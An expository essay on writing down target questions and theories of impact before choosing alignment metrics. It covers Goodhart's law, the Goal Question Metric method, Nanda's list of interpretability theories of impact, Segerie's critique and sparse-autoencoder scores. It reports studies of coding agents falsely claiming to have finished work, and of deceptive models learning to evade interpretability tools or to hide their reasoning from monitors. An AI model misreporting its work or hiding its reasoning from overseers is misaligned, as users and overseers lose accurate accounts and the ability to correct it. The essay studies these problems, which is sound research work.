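# Stating the target question and theory of impact before choosing an alignment metric

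## From a worry about AI to a number that can be measured

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs a £15 million international fund for this work because, according to its *The Alignment Project*, future systems may operate in ways that people cannot fully understand or control without advances in alignment. Applicants must address one of two challenges described in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place.

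No single experiment can answer questions of that breadth. For each experiment, researchers have to choose a model, a set of tasks and usually a score. Published agendas narrow the choice a little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes among its urgent priorities evaluations that hold up when a model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers must still decide which behavior to test for and how to score it. If they make these choices as they go, a project that began with a worry about deception can end as an effort to raise a percentage without anyone having stated how it relates to deception.

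One remedy is to write down, before choosing the score, which alignment problem the project addresses, how solving it would help, and what result would count as progress. UK AISI's alignment team describes a similar approach to whole research agendas in a post on its plans. The team sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, looks for gaps in it, and expects to restate many of them as well-defined subproblems.

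### The links of the chain

A project's *target question* is the question about alignment that it should help to answer, stated without reference to any particular measure. For the worry that an AI system may deceive its overseers, one possible target question is whether a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, tells its user when it knows that it has failed. This question covers only a small part of the worry. A team that studies reports of failure will learn little about whether a model states falsehoods under pressure or conceals a plan. The choice of question also determines which existing tests are useful. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 examples that tempt models to lie, but by design it counts only explicit falsehoods, so it would not count an agent that keeps quiet about a failure as lying.

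The *theory of impact* is the stated chain of steps from a research result to safer AI. Some authors call it a "theory of change", a term common in development aid. For the coding agent, the chain might be that a good measure of disclosure lets developers train agents to admit failures, users who read the admissions check or redo the work, and less faulty software goes into use. Each step is a factual claim that may be false. For example, users might skim past the admissions, and then better disclosure would not keep faulty software out of use.

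There is at least some evidence for the initial worry. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real development sessions and found a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own work in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had backed down, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns. The theory of impact depends mostly on cases where no user notices the problem, which are harder to study.

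The next item is the *progress criterion*, the result that the team says in advance would count as progress on the target question. A team can omit it or word it so loosely that every outcome satisfies it, as with "We will improve our understanding of agent honesty." A criterion such as "On new tasks, the agent will admit at least 80 of every 100 failures it knows about" is specific enough that a result could fail to meet it.

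*Operationalization* turns the concept into a task and a measure that someone can score, and the *metric* is the number the project reports and tries to improve. The task may miss the behavior the project wants to measure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) points out that earlier tests of agents' self-reports either deliberately obstructed the work or relied on programmatic checks that a task had failed. Neither design shows whether an agent given a long but feasible job will finish it, or whether it will say so if it doesn't. Even a well-chosen task can yield the wrong metric, because a project can calculate several different percentages from the same logs.

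Social scientists have dealt with such problems for decades, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of their frameworks to AI. The framework starts with a background concept, the loose cluster of meanings around a word such as "honesty". Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to observable things, and only then build instruments and take measurements. This separation lets people debate the definition without debating the instrument. In the paper's running example, a team wants to measure text that demeans social groups and defines it through linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal. Before anyone labels an output, a colleague can object that the patterns leave out common slurs.

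Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) write in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine-learning researchers often "appear to jump straight" from background concept to instrument. The concept's meaning is then decided within annotation guidelines and scoring rules, where outsiders can hardly examine it. The paper's framework covers the steps from concept to measurement, and a theory of impact adds a claim about what people will do with the result.

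### An agent that admits half of its failures

An invented example shows how much the choice of metric matters. A coding agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 100. Its log contains plain evidence of each failure, such as a failed test, so it is fair to say the agent knows about all of them. It correctly reports its 900 successes and 50 of its failures, but reports the other 50 failures as successes.

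The developer can compute two percentages. Report accuracy, the share of all reports that are true, is (900 + 50) / 1,000, or 95%. Disclosure, the share of failures that the agent admits, is 50 / 100, or 50%. The developer then releases a better coding agent, which fails 40 of 1,000 tasks and admits 20 of those failures. Report accuracy rises to (960 + 20) / 1,000, or 98%, because the new agent fails less often, but disclosure stays at 50% because the agent is no more likely to admit a failure.

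The reason is visible in the algebra. If *p* is the share of tasks that the agent fails and *d* is disclosure, then

report accuracy = 1 − *p*(1 − *d*).

A developer can raise the result by raising *d*, which the target question is about, or by lowering *p*, which is ordinary progress in programming. Two more invented agents show how much the measures can differ.

| Invented agent | Failures in 1,000 tasks | Failures admitted | Report accuracy | Disclosure |
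|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 50 | 95% | 50% |
| Better coder | 40 | 20 | 98% | 50% |
| Better coder, less candid | 40 | 10 | 97% | 25% |
| Original coder, more candid | 100 | 70 | 97% | 70% |

On report accuracy the last two agents tie. On disclosure one is nearly three times as good as the other.

Suppose that the team had started by writing "make agents more honest". Either metric fits that statement, so the team could present the rise from 95% to 98% as progress on honesty without contradicting it. If the team had instead written "raise the share of known failures that the agent reports to its user", it would have had to reject report accuracy as the main metric, because accuracy can rise while that share stays the same or falls. It also could not have counted the better coder as progress.

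A team that wants to know how often users come away with a false belief should measure report accuracy. Users of the better coder receive 20 false assurances per 1,000 tasks, down from 50. Both target questions are reasonable. The written statement commits the team to one of them before it has seen which number looks better.

The specific wording also has problems. An agent that declared every task a failure would score 100% on disclosure, so a careful team would also limit false alarms. The team would also need to define "knows". Smyth and colleagues compare the agent's final response with its own record of its actions, which requires no guess about intent. Ren and colleagues ask a model the same question with and without pressure. They treat a consistent answer without pressure as the model's belief and count a contradiction under pressure as a lie. A team could defend either approach,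 but the two could give different denominators for the same 1,000 tasks.

A pattern close to the invented case appears in real data. Smyth and colleagues gave agents five file-review jobs, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and used the tool calls to record which files each agent opened. Across twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs they either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-terra gave a misleading account in 74 of 100 runs and GPT-5.6-sol in 56. The whole apparent improvement in honesty comes from sol opening every file more often, in 41 runs against terra's 18. Among incomplete runs, terra admitted the gap in 8 of 82 and sol in 3 of 59. These counts are too small to establish that sol is less candid, but they give no sign that it is more candid.

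Ren and colleagues found a similar split between knowledge and honesty. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with factual accuracy and −59.9% with the paper's honesty score. They also note that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models give accurate and factual information, a description under which a model becomes more "honest" by learning more facts.

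In all these cases the metric differs from the target before anyone optimizes the metric, and optimization can widen the difference. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the best-known statement of this effect to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that monetary measures broke down once central banks adopted them as targets. Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

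El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that how bad the effect gets depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If that distribution has a long tail, meaning very large discrepancies are not too rare, a search for extreme scores tends to find cases where the discrepancy is extreme but the goal value is not. They call the law weak when over-optimizing the metric is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. Writing down the target does not change the tails, but it gives the team something to check the metric against.

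### Heilmeier's questions and the Goal Question Metric method

The habit of demanding such statements is older than alignment research. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defense research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, drew up eight questions for anyone proposing a project. DARPA still puts them to every proposed research program and lists them in its *Heilmeier Catechism*. Proposers must state their goal without jargon, then describe how people pursue it today and where current practice falls short. They must also explain what is new in their approach, why it should work, who cares, and what difference success would make. Finally, they must give the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the mid-term and final "exams" that would show success.

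Heilmeier's ban on jargon requires proposers to state their target question plainly, the answer to "Who cares?" is a theory of impact, and the exams are progress criteria. He left it to proposers to turn the exams into metrics. Suppose the proposer for the coding agent answered his first question, about objectives, with a goal about admitting failure, and his eighth, about exams, with "agents whose reports are 98% accurate". The second answer would be a valid exam but wouldn't test the stated goal, and a reader would have to notice the mismatch.

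Software engineers worked on that step at about the same time. In the late 1970s Victor Basili and David Weiss had to decide what to measure to understand the changes and defects in a set of flight dynamics projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Their answer became the Goal Question Metric method. *The Goal Question Metric Approach*, by Basili, Caldiera and Rombach, argues that measurement has to run from the top down because software has too many countable features (lines of code, defects, hours, complexity) for the counts alone to show which ones matter or how to interpret them. A team first states a goal, then asks questions whose answers would show whether it is reaching the goal, and only then picks metrics that answer the questions.

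The goal follows a template with four slots: a purpose, an issue, an object and a viewpoint. The middle column below gives a shortened version of an example from Basili and colleagues about a firm that handles requests to change its software. The right-hand column applies the same template to the invented coding agent.

| Part of the model | Change requests | Invented coding agent |
|---|---|---|
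| Purpose | Improve | Improve |
| Issue | Timeliness | Disclosure of known failures |
| Object | Processing of change requests | The agent's final reports |
| Viewpoint | Project manager | A user who does not read the logs |
| Question | How fast is processing now? | How often does the agent admit a failure it knows about? |
| Metrics | Average cycle time; standard deviation; share of cases over an upper limit | Admitted known failures divided by all known failures |
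| Question | Is performance improving? | Does the agent also report failures that did not happen? |
| Metrics | Current average cycle time as a percentage of the baseline average; the manager's own rating | Successes reported as failures, divided by all successes |

For change requests, timeliness concerns elapsed time, so the team measures cycle time. "Improving" implies a comparison, so the team divides the current average by an earlier one, and a result under 100% means that requests now go through faster. The number of requests processed is just as easy to count, but it measures neither how long requests take nor whether that time has improved, so the team leaves it out. In the right-hand column, the choice of metric depends heavily on the viewpoint. For an insurer who pays for every false assurance, report accuracy would again be the natural metric.

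*The Goal/Question/Metric Method*, a later handbook by van Solingen and Berghout (1999), has the project team write down the answer it expects to each question before any data arrive. One team predicted that 60% of failures after delivery would be minor, 30% major and 10% fatal. The measurers then draft the charts with simulated results, and the project team has to approve the plans before collection begins. These steps are meant partly to stop people from believing afterwards that they knew the outcome all along.

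The handbook grew out of work at Schlumberger Retail Petroleum Systems, a maker of equipment for petrol stations. The company's first measurement program had no clear goal, and staff collected data that nobody used while lacking other data they needed. The case shows what can go wrong without a goal. It is weaker evidence that the method fixes the problem, because it comes from people who adopted the method and then wrote its manual.

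### Statements that constrain and statements that do not

A written statement can be expected to affect what a team does because it excludes options and gives other people something to check the team against. A *constraining statement* rules out at least one metric, method or conclusion that the team could otherwise have chosen. A *ritual statement* rules out none, so writing it changes nothing. One can tell them apart by listing the team's options and crossing off those the statement forbids. "Make agents more honest" forbids neither report accuracy nor disclosure, so it is a ritual statement for a team choosing between those two metrics. It would be a constraining statement if the options included a project on making agents faster, so the label depends on which options the team had.

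Even a precise statement can fail. A team that has already seen the 98% and 50% results can write a precise statement that favors the 98%. Or the team may write it before seeing the results, but nobody reads it again.

Development aid has long tested this practice, because donors often require a theory of change from the organizations they fund. The Asia Foundation, an aid organization, let researchers at the London School of Economics study how its country programs used theirs. Valters (2014) reported in *Theories of Change in International Development* that staff often found writing them helpful, but that some of the resulting accounts reflected donors' interests more than conditions on the ground. In the companion piece *Six Key Findings on the Use of Theories of Change*, Valters (2014) warned that the exercise can create an illusion of serious reflection, and that people may select evidence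 to fit a theory they have already settled on. Green (2014), in *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used*, feared that the practice would become a "tickbox exercise", as had happened with the logframe, an earlier planning form used in aid.

Valters's account complicates the case for outside checking. A staff member in the foundation's Philippines office called the process very effective for clarifying ideas, but said this was "because we never have to publish it". A former regional director said that the foundation could not write down some drivers of change. Publication lets others check a statement, but it also gives writers a reason to say something safe. Aid workers have governments and donors to worry about. Alignment researchers may well feel similar pressure from funders, employers and reviewers, although Valters's study cannot show that they do.

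### Four questions to put to each case

To find out whether a particular statement constrained anyone, we have to look at its history. The same four questions apply to a list of research motives, a benchmark or a clinical trial.

1. **Did the authors write the statement before they chose the metric?** A later statement can explain a choice well, but it cannot have shaped it. Early does not have to mean frozen. Wallach and colleagues note that cost and feasibility often send researchers back to revise a definition, and Basili and colleagues expect every model to need refinement. A revision does little harm if readers can see it. Clinical trials go furthest here, with rules that make investigators define in advance the effect they will estimate, the "estimand".

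2. **What did the statement rule out?** The answer should name an option that the authors might really have taken. For the coding agent that is report accuracy, which is easy to compute and flatters every improvement in programming skill.

3. **Who could check it?** A checker needs the statement and also enough data to compute what the authors left out. A reader who learns only that reports are 98% accurate cannot work out disclosure. Given the failure rate of 4% as well, the formula above yields 50% at once. Reviews of safety benchmarks ask a related question about construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the concept it is said to measure.

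4. **What happened when metric and target came apart?** The team with the better coder could switch to disclosure, keep report accuracy and drop the claim about honesty, or quietly redefine honesty as accuracy. Only the last of these leaves the statement without effect. Sometimes the two never visibly diverge, or nobody looks, and then even a precise and early statement has not yet had to exclude anything that its authors wanted.

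## The 2022 list of reasons why interpretability might reduce AI risk

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes, often by examining its activations, the numbers it produces internally while processing an input. In mechanistic interpretability, the most detailed kind, they try to identify the algorithm that the network's small components carry out together. A researcher can spend months studying how one small model completes one kind of sentence, and it is not obvious how that work makes people safer.

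In March 2022, Neel Nanda was doing interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic and had heard many different arguments for how it could reduce existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) sets out 19 of them, as a first step towards thinking more clearly about his own work. Several came from an earlier post in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had summarized the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Nanda warned that he had not thought hard about the categories, and later estimated that he wrote the list in one to three hours. When the host of the podcast AXRP (2023) asked why he does this research, he first said that it is fun, then discussed the difficulty of telling aligned systems from ones that have learned to deceive.

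The entries overlap, but they fall roughly into five groups. Some involve checking a model for misalignment, or specifically for deception, during or after training. Others would change the training, for example by giving a model feedback on its reasons as well as its answers. Some would help researchers learn why models fail, whether the failures people fear occur, and what larger models will do. Several would reduce risk by changing what people do. AI companies might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems, and regulators could demand audits. The most speculative entries involve extracting knowledge from a system without deploying it as an agent, or training AIs to interpret other AIs. Entry 14, which fits none of these groups, raises the possibility that the field doesn't need a theory of impact, since it is hard to imagine a world in which understanding black-box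 systems would not help.

Nanda suggested that readers rate each entry out of ten, and he tried this with a small discussion group. The group rated speeding up alignment research in general highest, followed by auditing for deception, auditing a fully trained model, and evidence about threat models. Predicting future systems and improving human feedback were in the middle, and regulation and cooperation between developers came last. The last of the 20 entries in the published list, which Nanda credits to Tao Lin, does not appear in the ratings, so Nanda probably added it later.

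### Four routes and the metrics they call for

Nanda didn't attach a metric to any of these routes. We can derive one by asking which factual step in the route the research must make true, and what measurement would show that it had done so.

Auditing for deception means examining a trained model for signs that it is deceiving its overseers. Nanda considered this much less demanding than a full audit and thought researchers might manage it by inspecting random parts of a network. To measure progress, a team needs to test its tool on models it already knows to be honest or deceptive, for instance because it trained some of them to deceive, and record how often the tool misses deceptive models and how often it flags honest ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a tool catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones,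 so only about 15% of its alarms are right. The tool could still be a good way to choose models for closer study. For a company that wants to release whatever passes, the one deceptive model that the tool missed matters most. Neither calculation uses the share of the network that the team can explain.

The entry on human feedback proposes training models to do the right things for the right reasons. To check whether this worked, the developer has to test the trained model in new situations where a good reason and a bad one lead to different behavior. Reusing the interpretability tool for this test would be a mistake, because training may have taught the model to evade it. Suppose a model gives 100 deceptive answers in 1,000 and the tool detects 80 of them. After the developer trains against the tool, the model gives 45 deceptive answers and the tool detects 5. Detected deception has dropped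 by 94%, but actual deception has dropped by only 55%. The developer would also need to know how much ordinary feedback, at the same cost, would have reduced actual deception.

This danger was behind the most interesting disagreement in Nanda's discussion group. He favored auditing finished models and doubted that a tool would keep working if it were used in training. He argued that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even a skilled deceiver might not know how to hide them. Others thought a sophisticated deceiver might learn to avoid incriminating thoughts at the moment of deception, whereas a tool used during training could steer the model away from deception while its attempts were still clumsy. The two sides would need different experiments, because only the second has to show that its tool keeps working under pressure from training.

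In another entry, Nanda proposes looking for real examples of theorized threats, such as inner misalignment, in which a model learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. A good result shifts a well-informed person's belief in either direction. Suppose researchers think a model is equally likely to pursue a long-term plan or follow a bundle of simple habits. If a certain internal pattern appears in 90% of planners and 80% of habit-followers, finding it raises the probability of planning only from 50% to 53%. If it appears in 90% of planners and 10% of habit-followers, the probability rises to 90%. The quantity to improve is therefore the ratio between the two rates, which a team can estimate only on models whose workings it already knows. Nanda also hoped that such examples would persuade skeptics. A team with that aim would do well to ask skeptics beforehand what evidence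 would change their minds.

The entry on future systems compares interpretability to a search for scientific laws that describe how models change with size. Its example is the induction head, a component that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text and that appears rather suddenly during training. The obvious test is for a team to write down which abilities a larger model will have before it exists, then check whether those predictions were more accurate than ones made by extending the curves from earlier models. Even a complete explanation of an ability already observed would not count.

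### Three questions from a 2023 workshop

In July and August 2023, the organizer of a session at the Alignment Workshop for AI Researchers turned Nanda's list into an exercise. Many attendees were excited about studying the inside of models, and the organizer wanted them to think through what they were aiming for and why. The write-up, *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), describes 11 possible applications and three questions to ask about each.

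One question is how much human understanding the application needs. Finding out whether a model plans ahead would probably require a lot. Finding adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a model misbehave, might require none, because researchers can train another model to search for them. The organizer wrote "model internals" in the title instead of "interpretability" to avoid assuming that anyone has to understand what the internals mean.

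Participants also had to consider how complete or rigorous the work must be. A team that finds a dangerous capability has learned something useful even if its method is crude. If it finds nothing, it can conclude that nothing was there only if its search was extremely thorough. So a completeness score makes much more sense for a team that wants to rule something out than for one looking for examples.

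The remaining question is whether the application needs model internals at all. Developers can already steer a model's behavior with prompts or further training. To check for manipulation skills, they can train a copy of the model to be manipulative and measure how well it does. A team that acknowledges these simpler methods has to compare its own method with them, because its method is worth using only if it is better in some respect. The exercise improved on Nanda's list in this respect, because the list doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

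Participants picked the applications that excited them most and, for a couple of these, discussed concretely what success would look like and how the application might fail. They were keenest on auditing, general scientific understanding, and "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge or skills from a model. They also liked mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model produces an answer for an unusual internal reason, even if nobody can say what the reason is, and eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that a model has but that its developers cannot train it to report.

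The diversity of motives surprised the organizer, who had also expected more skepticism about those last two ideas. Three people who gave feedback before the workshop had each named a different favorite. This is weak evidence from people who chose to attend a session on the subject, but it suggests that researchers with similar methods had quite different goals. The write-up doesn't mention any participant changing a project or a metric as a result. It proposes sorting existing research by theory of impact as a future exercise, which would have been a harder test.

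### Segerie's case for pursuing each goal directly

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety and later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, once gave a talk on AI risks followed by a presentation on interpretability. Someone in the audience asked what the point of the interpretability presentation was. Segerie answered in an August 2023 post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, that there was not much point. The post began as a critique of Nanda's list and went through nearly every entry.

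Segerie wrote that perhaps his main problem with interpretability is that it reinforces the idea that people must build powerful, dangerous AIs and then align them. His objection most relevant to choosing a metric is that interpretability research often pursues too many objectives at once. Optimizing for several things together is very hard, so he would separate the objectives and find the best method for each. For most of the entries on Nanda's list, he thinks the best method is something other than interpretability. People who want AI companies to cooperate should work on governance and on persuading experts. People who want models to act for the right reasons could try process-based training, which rewards the steps of a model's reasoning as well as the result. Auditors in 2023 questioned models and judged the answers, and interpretability had played no part in finding the tricks that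 got around GPT's safeguards.

If he is right, a team that names a route must compare its method with the most direct alternative for that route, and a rising score alone is little evidence that the method is worth using. The argument is weaker as a case against the whole field, because a method could be second best for five purposes and still be worth having. In a later review of the post, he granted that interpretability might help a little with several goals at once, and said he now thought this objection was less important.

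Segerie doubted that inspecting random parts of a model would help audit it for deception. One of the best-known results at the time explained why GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes a certain sentence with "Mary" rather than "John", and he could not see how such results would lead to a lie detector. He cited Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the two highest levels offer some way to deal with deceptive models. Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

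He also quoted a subtler problem from Hubinger. A model might seize power if it got the chance without ever having planned to, much as a factory's cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. An auditor would then find no deceptive thoughts, because the model has not had any yet. This is also a problem for the metric derived above, because models trained to deceive may be actively thinking about deception. A tool's success rate on them could therefore overstate how well it would work on a model that would seize power given the chance but has not yet thought about doing so.

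Segerie pointed out that Nanda's own example of how interpretability could help predict future systems counts against the idea. Researchers noticed the sudden gain in copying ability by tracking the model's errors and giving it random sequences to repeat. Interpretability then showed that induction heads appear at the same time. Researchers also observed "grokking", in which a model abruptly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples, before they explained it. A commenter on Segerie's post objected that nobody expects today's tools to predict the future, and that better ones might. That is a fair defense of the route, but the commenter was also conceding that it had no successes to show.

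### The replies

Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach, arguing that people can rarely foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough. Other replies focused more on the choice of goals and measures.

In the comments under the post, Hubinger complained that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability but had left out his view that the alternatives are even harder. Segerie wanted to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Hubinger replied that a deceptive model need not write its deception down legibly, and that training it not to write down deceptive reasoning might only make it better at hiding it. He also suggested another way interpretability could reduce risk, since good safety evaluations will probably need it. Hubinger accepted Segerie's demand that interpretability be compared with the alternatives,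 but disagreed about which would do better.

Segerie had specifically asked the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected to achieve, in effect a theory of impact and a progress criterion. Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied below the post, speaking for himself. He sees the work mainly as a bet on new "affordances", capabilities that others can use to build alignment techniques. For example, if researchers could verify what a model is "thinking about" as it answers, two AIs debating a question could criticize each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments.

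Shah said that he does not usually try very hard to work backward from such theories to day-to-day work, because it is hard to predict which affordances will emerge. He chooses projects by whether they extend what interpretability can do. By that standard, he had become less keen on working out by hand how a model performs a simple algorithmic task, since such projects kept reusing the same well-tested techniques. He was keener on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, partly because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at them. So one experienced researcher had a rule that excluded some projects, but it concerned the progress of the field, and he could have applied it without any of Nanda's 19 arguments.

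Ryan Greenblatt came closest to proposing a criterion for progress. In a series of comments, Greenblatt argued that mechanistic interpretability probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. To meet that standard, researchers would have to be able to divide a model into parts, pick one at random, and almost always explain 90% of the optimization that training had put into that part. Roughly speaking, an AI built from such explanations should perform as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute.

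This is much stricter than the more usual measure, the share of a model's loss (its prediction error) that an explanation accounts for. Suppose, for example, that training a model spans six tenfold increases in compute, and each lowers the loss by the same amount. A model trained with a tenth of the compute then gets five-sixths of the improvement, or 83%. An explanation that captures half of the improvement matches a model trained with a thousandth of the compute, and it must capture 99.2% to match one trained with 90% of the compute. Greenblatt's own estimate of the share needed was "well above 99%". He estimated that a study of curve detectors, components that respond to curved lines in images, explained about 50% of the loss and probably well under 10% of the optimization.

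A team that adopted Greenblatt's criterion could no longer choose which parts to explain, or present explaining 50% of the loss as being halfway to the goal. The criterion is a constraining statement in the sense used earlier, although it was made in a comment on a forum post and no one was obliged to follow it.

In a later review of his post, Segerie was more than 90% confident that he had been right about prediction, since interpretability still had not reliably predicted future systems. He also could not name a mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. He withdrew his warning that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish. He decided that "out of reach" had been a little too strong for auditing deception, and proposed saying instead that auditing without interpretability was currently much simpler.

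By 2025, a reader of the same post thought that even this part of the critique was out of date, citing an OpenAI study of a model that had learned to cheat on its tasks. That model and the original both scored 0% on the study's main test of misaligned behavior, but an internal feature that the researchers associated with a "toxic persona" was more active in the model that cheated. Segerie had asked for this kind of comparison, in which a model's internals reveal a difference that the main behavioral score missed, though the result does not show that the model was deceiving anyone.

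### Whether the list ruled anything out

Nanda reviewed his own post at the end of 2023. He was very satisfied with the result of a few hours' work, and several people had told him they appreciated it. But he went back and forth on how valuable it is to think about theories of impact day to day, as opposed to "just trying to do good science". Either way, he preferred to keep several theories in mind rather than work backward carefully from a single fragile one. He largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's replies to Segerie.

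A good argument for this preference is that a theory of impact with five steps, each with a 70% chance of holding, has only about a 17% chance of holding as a whole. A researcher deciding whether to enter the field should therefore consider more than one theory. The argument is much less useful to a researcher who has already started a project and must choose what to measure, because different theories require different measurements.

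Having 19 routes also makes it easy to justify a result afterwards. If a result has a 10% chance of looking relevant to any given route, and the routes are independent, the chance that it looks relevant to at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>19</sup>, or 86%, compared with 10% for a single route chosen in advance. Nanda's entries overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 10%.

A hypothetical team that explains 90% of how a small language model copies repeated names could link this result to any of the four routes discussed above.

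| Route | What the team could write | What it has not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing for deception | "Auditors could use our method to find deceptive circuits." | Correct and false alarms on models known to deceive |
| Better feedback | "Developers could reward sound internal reasoning." | Behavior in new situations after such training |
| Evidence about threat models | "Models can contain structured algorithms." | How often harmless models contain the same structure |
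| Future systems | "Larger models may use the same mechanism." | Forecasts made before anyone trains the larger model |

If none of these sentences convinced anyone, the team could still appeal to entry 14, that understanding is always useful. For a team choosing a metric, then, citing the list is a ritual statement. Nanda never offered the list as anything stricter. He collected arguments people were already making for work already under way, and recommended the list as an exercise for readers to find out what they believe. A reader who did the exercise, chose one entry and worked out how to test it would have a constraining statement, but would have done most of the work themselves.

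No paper or project seems to have chosen or dropped a metric because of the list, though it may have influenced decisions that nobody wrote down. Dozens of later posts link to it, including research plans, surveys of the field and reports of experiments. The documented responses are discussion, namely the workshop session, Segerie's critique and the replies to that critique.

Vague claims of impact remained common afterwards. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues place "could inform safety research" at the bottom of their scale of concreteness. They report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on interpretability that people can act on were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Their checklist for researchers begins with a specific problem to solve and later includes getting results that beat standard baselines such as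 prompting. The "Theory of Change" entry on the *Other interpretability* page of Shallow Review, a survey of safety research, names some conceptual frameworks and methods from physics to explore and then adds, 'Or be "pragmatic"'. The entry does not mention any step from the research to safer AI, although a single theory would be hard to write for a catch-all category.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a shorter list in December 2025 that, unlike the 2022 list, excludes some theories of change. The team says that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision, so the team chose theories that do not require high-confidence explanations. One is to find out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused. Researchers can do this with enough evidence about a single incident, without proving that the model is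 aligned. The team's criterion excludes the most demanding form of audit, in which a company releases a model because researchers have shown it to be safe.

The same team also came closest to dropping a metric. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda said he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve scores for how well sparse autoencoders could reconstruct a model. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for splitting activations into readable features. The team then began to ask what it could do with the tool, and tested it on practical tasks. His account does not mention the 2022 list.

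## Sparse autoencoders and the score that did not answer the question

The scores that Nanda's team stopped trying to improve measure how well a sparse autoencoder compresses a model's activations, based on how few features it uses and how closely it can rebuild the original activations from them. Researchers knew these scores were not the goal when they published them, and some said so in the same papers. But for much of 2024, they still used the scores to decide which new designs counted as progress.

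### From activations to features

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Interpreting these numbers, or neurons, one at a time often fails because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

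A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to recover those directions. It handles each list of activations, **x**, in three steps:

1. The *encoder* computes a value for every feature in a large dictionary. It multiplies **x** by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. The resulting list of values, *f*, is the *sparse code*. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, perhaps 50 have a value above zero for any one token.
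3. The *decoder* holds one direction, **d**<sub>i</sub>, for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, **x̂** = **b** + Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>**d**<sub>i</sub>, where **b** is a constant.

Nobody supplies a list of concepts. The autoencoder learns its features by minimizing a training loss over a very large number of activations:

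training loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, with λ controlling how strongly the use of features is penalized. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and try to say what those texts have in common.

As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate feature values, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose a token has a single active feature with a true value of 1, and λ is also 1. If the autoencoder gives the feature the value *f*, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + *f*, which is lowest at *f* = ½, so the autoencoder learns to represent the feature at half its real strength. Removing shrinkage was one aim of later designs.

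### What "95% recovered" means

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of active features per token. The usual score for fidelity is *loss recovered*. To compute it, researchers measure the language model's average loss in predicting the next token on the same text three times: once with the model intact, once with the activations at one point in the network replaced by zeros, and once with those activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction.

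loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − intact loss) / (loss with zeros − intact loss)

Suppose the intact model's loss is 3.0. It rises to 10.0 when the activations are replaced with zeros and to 3.35 when they are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Zeros add 7.0 to the loss and the reconstruction adds only 0.35, so the autoencoder recovers 6.65 / 7, or 95%.

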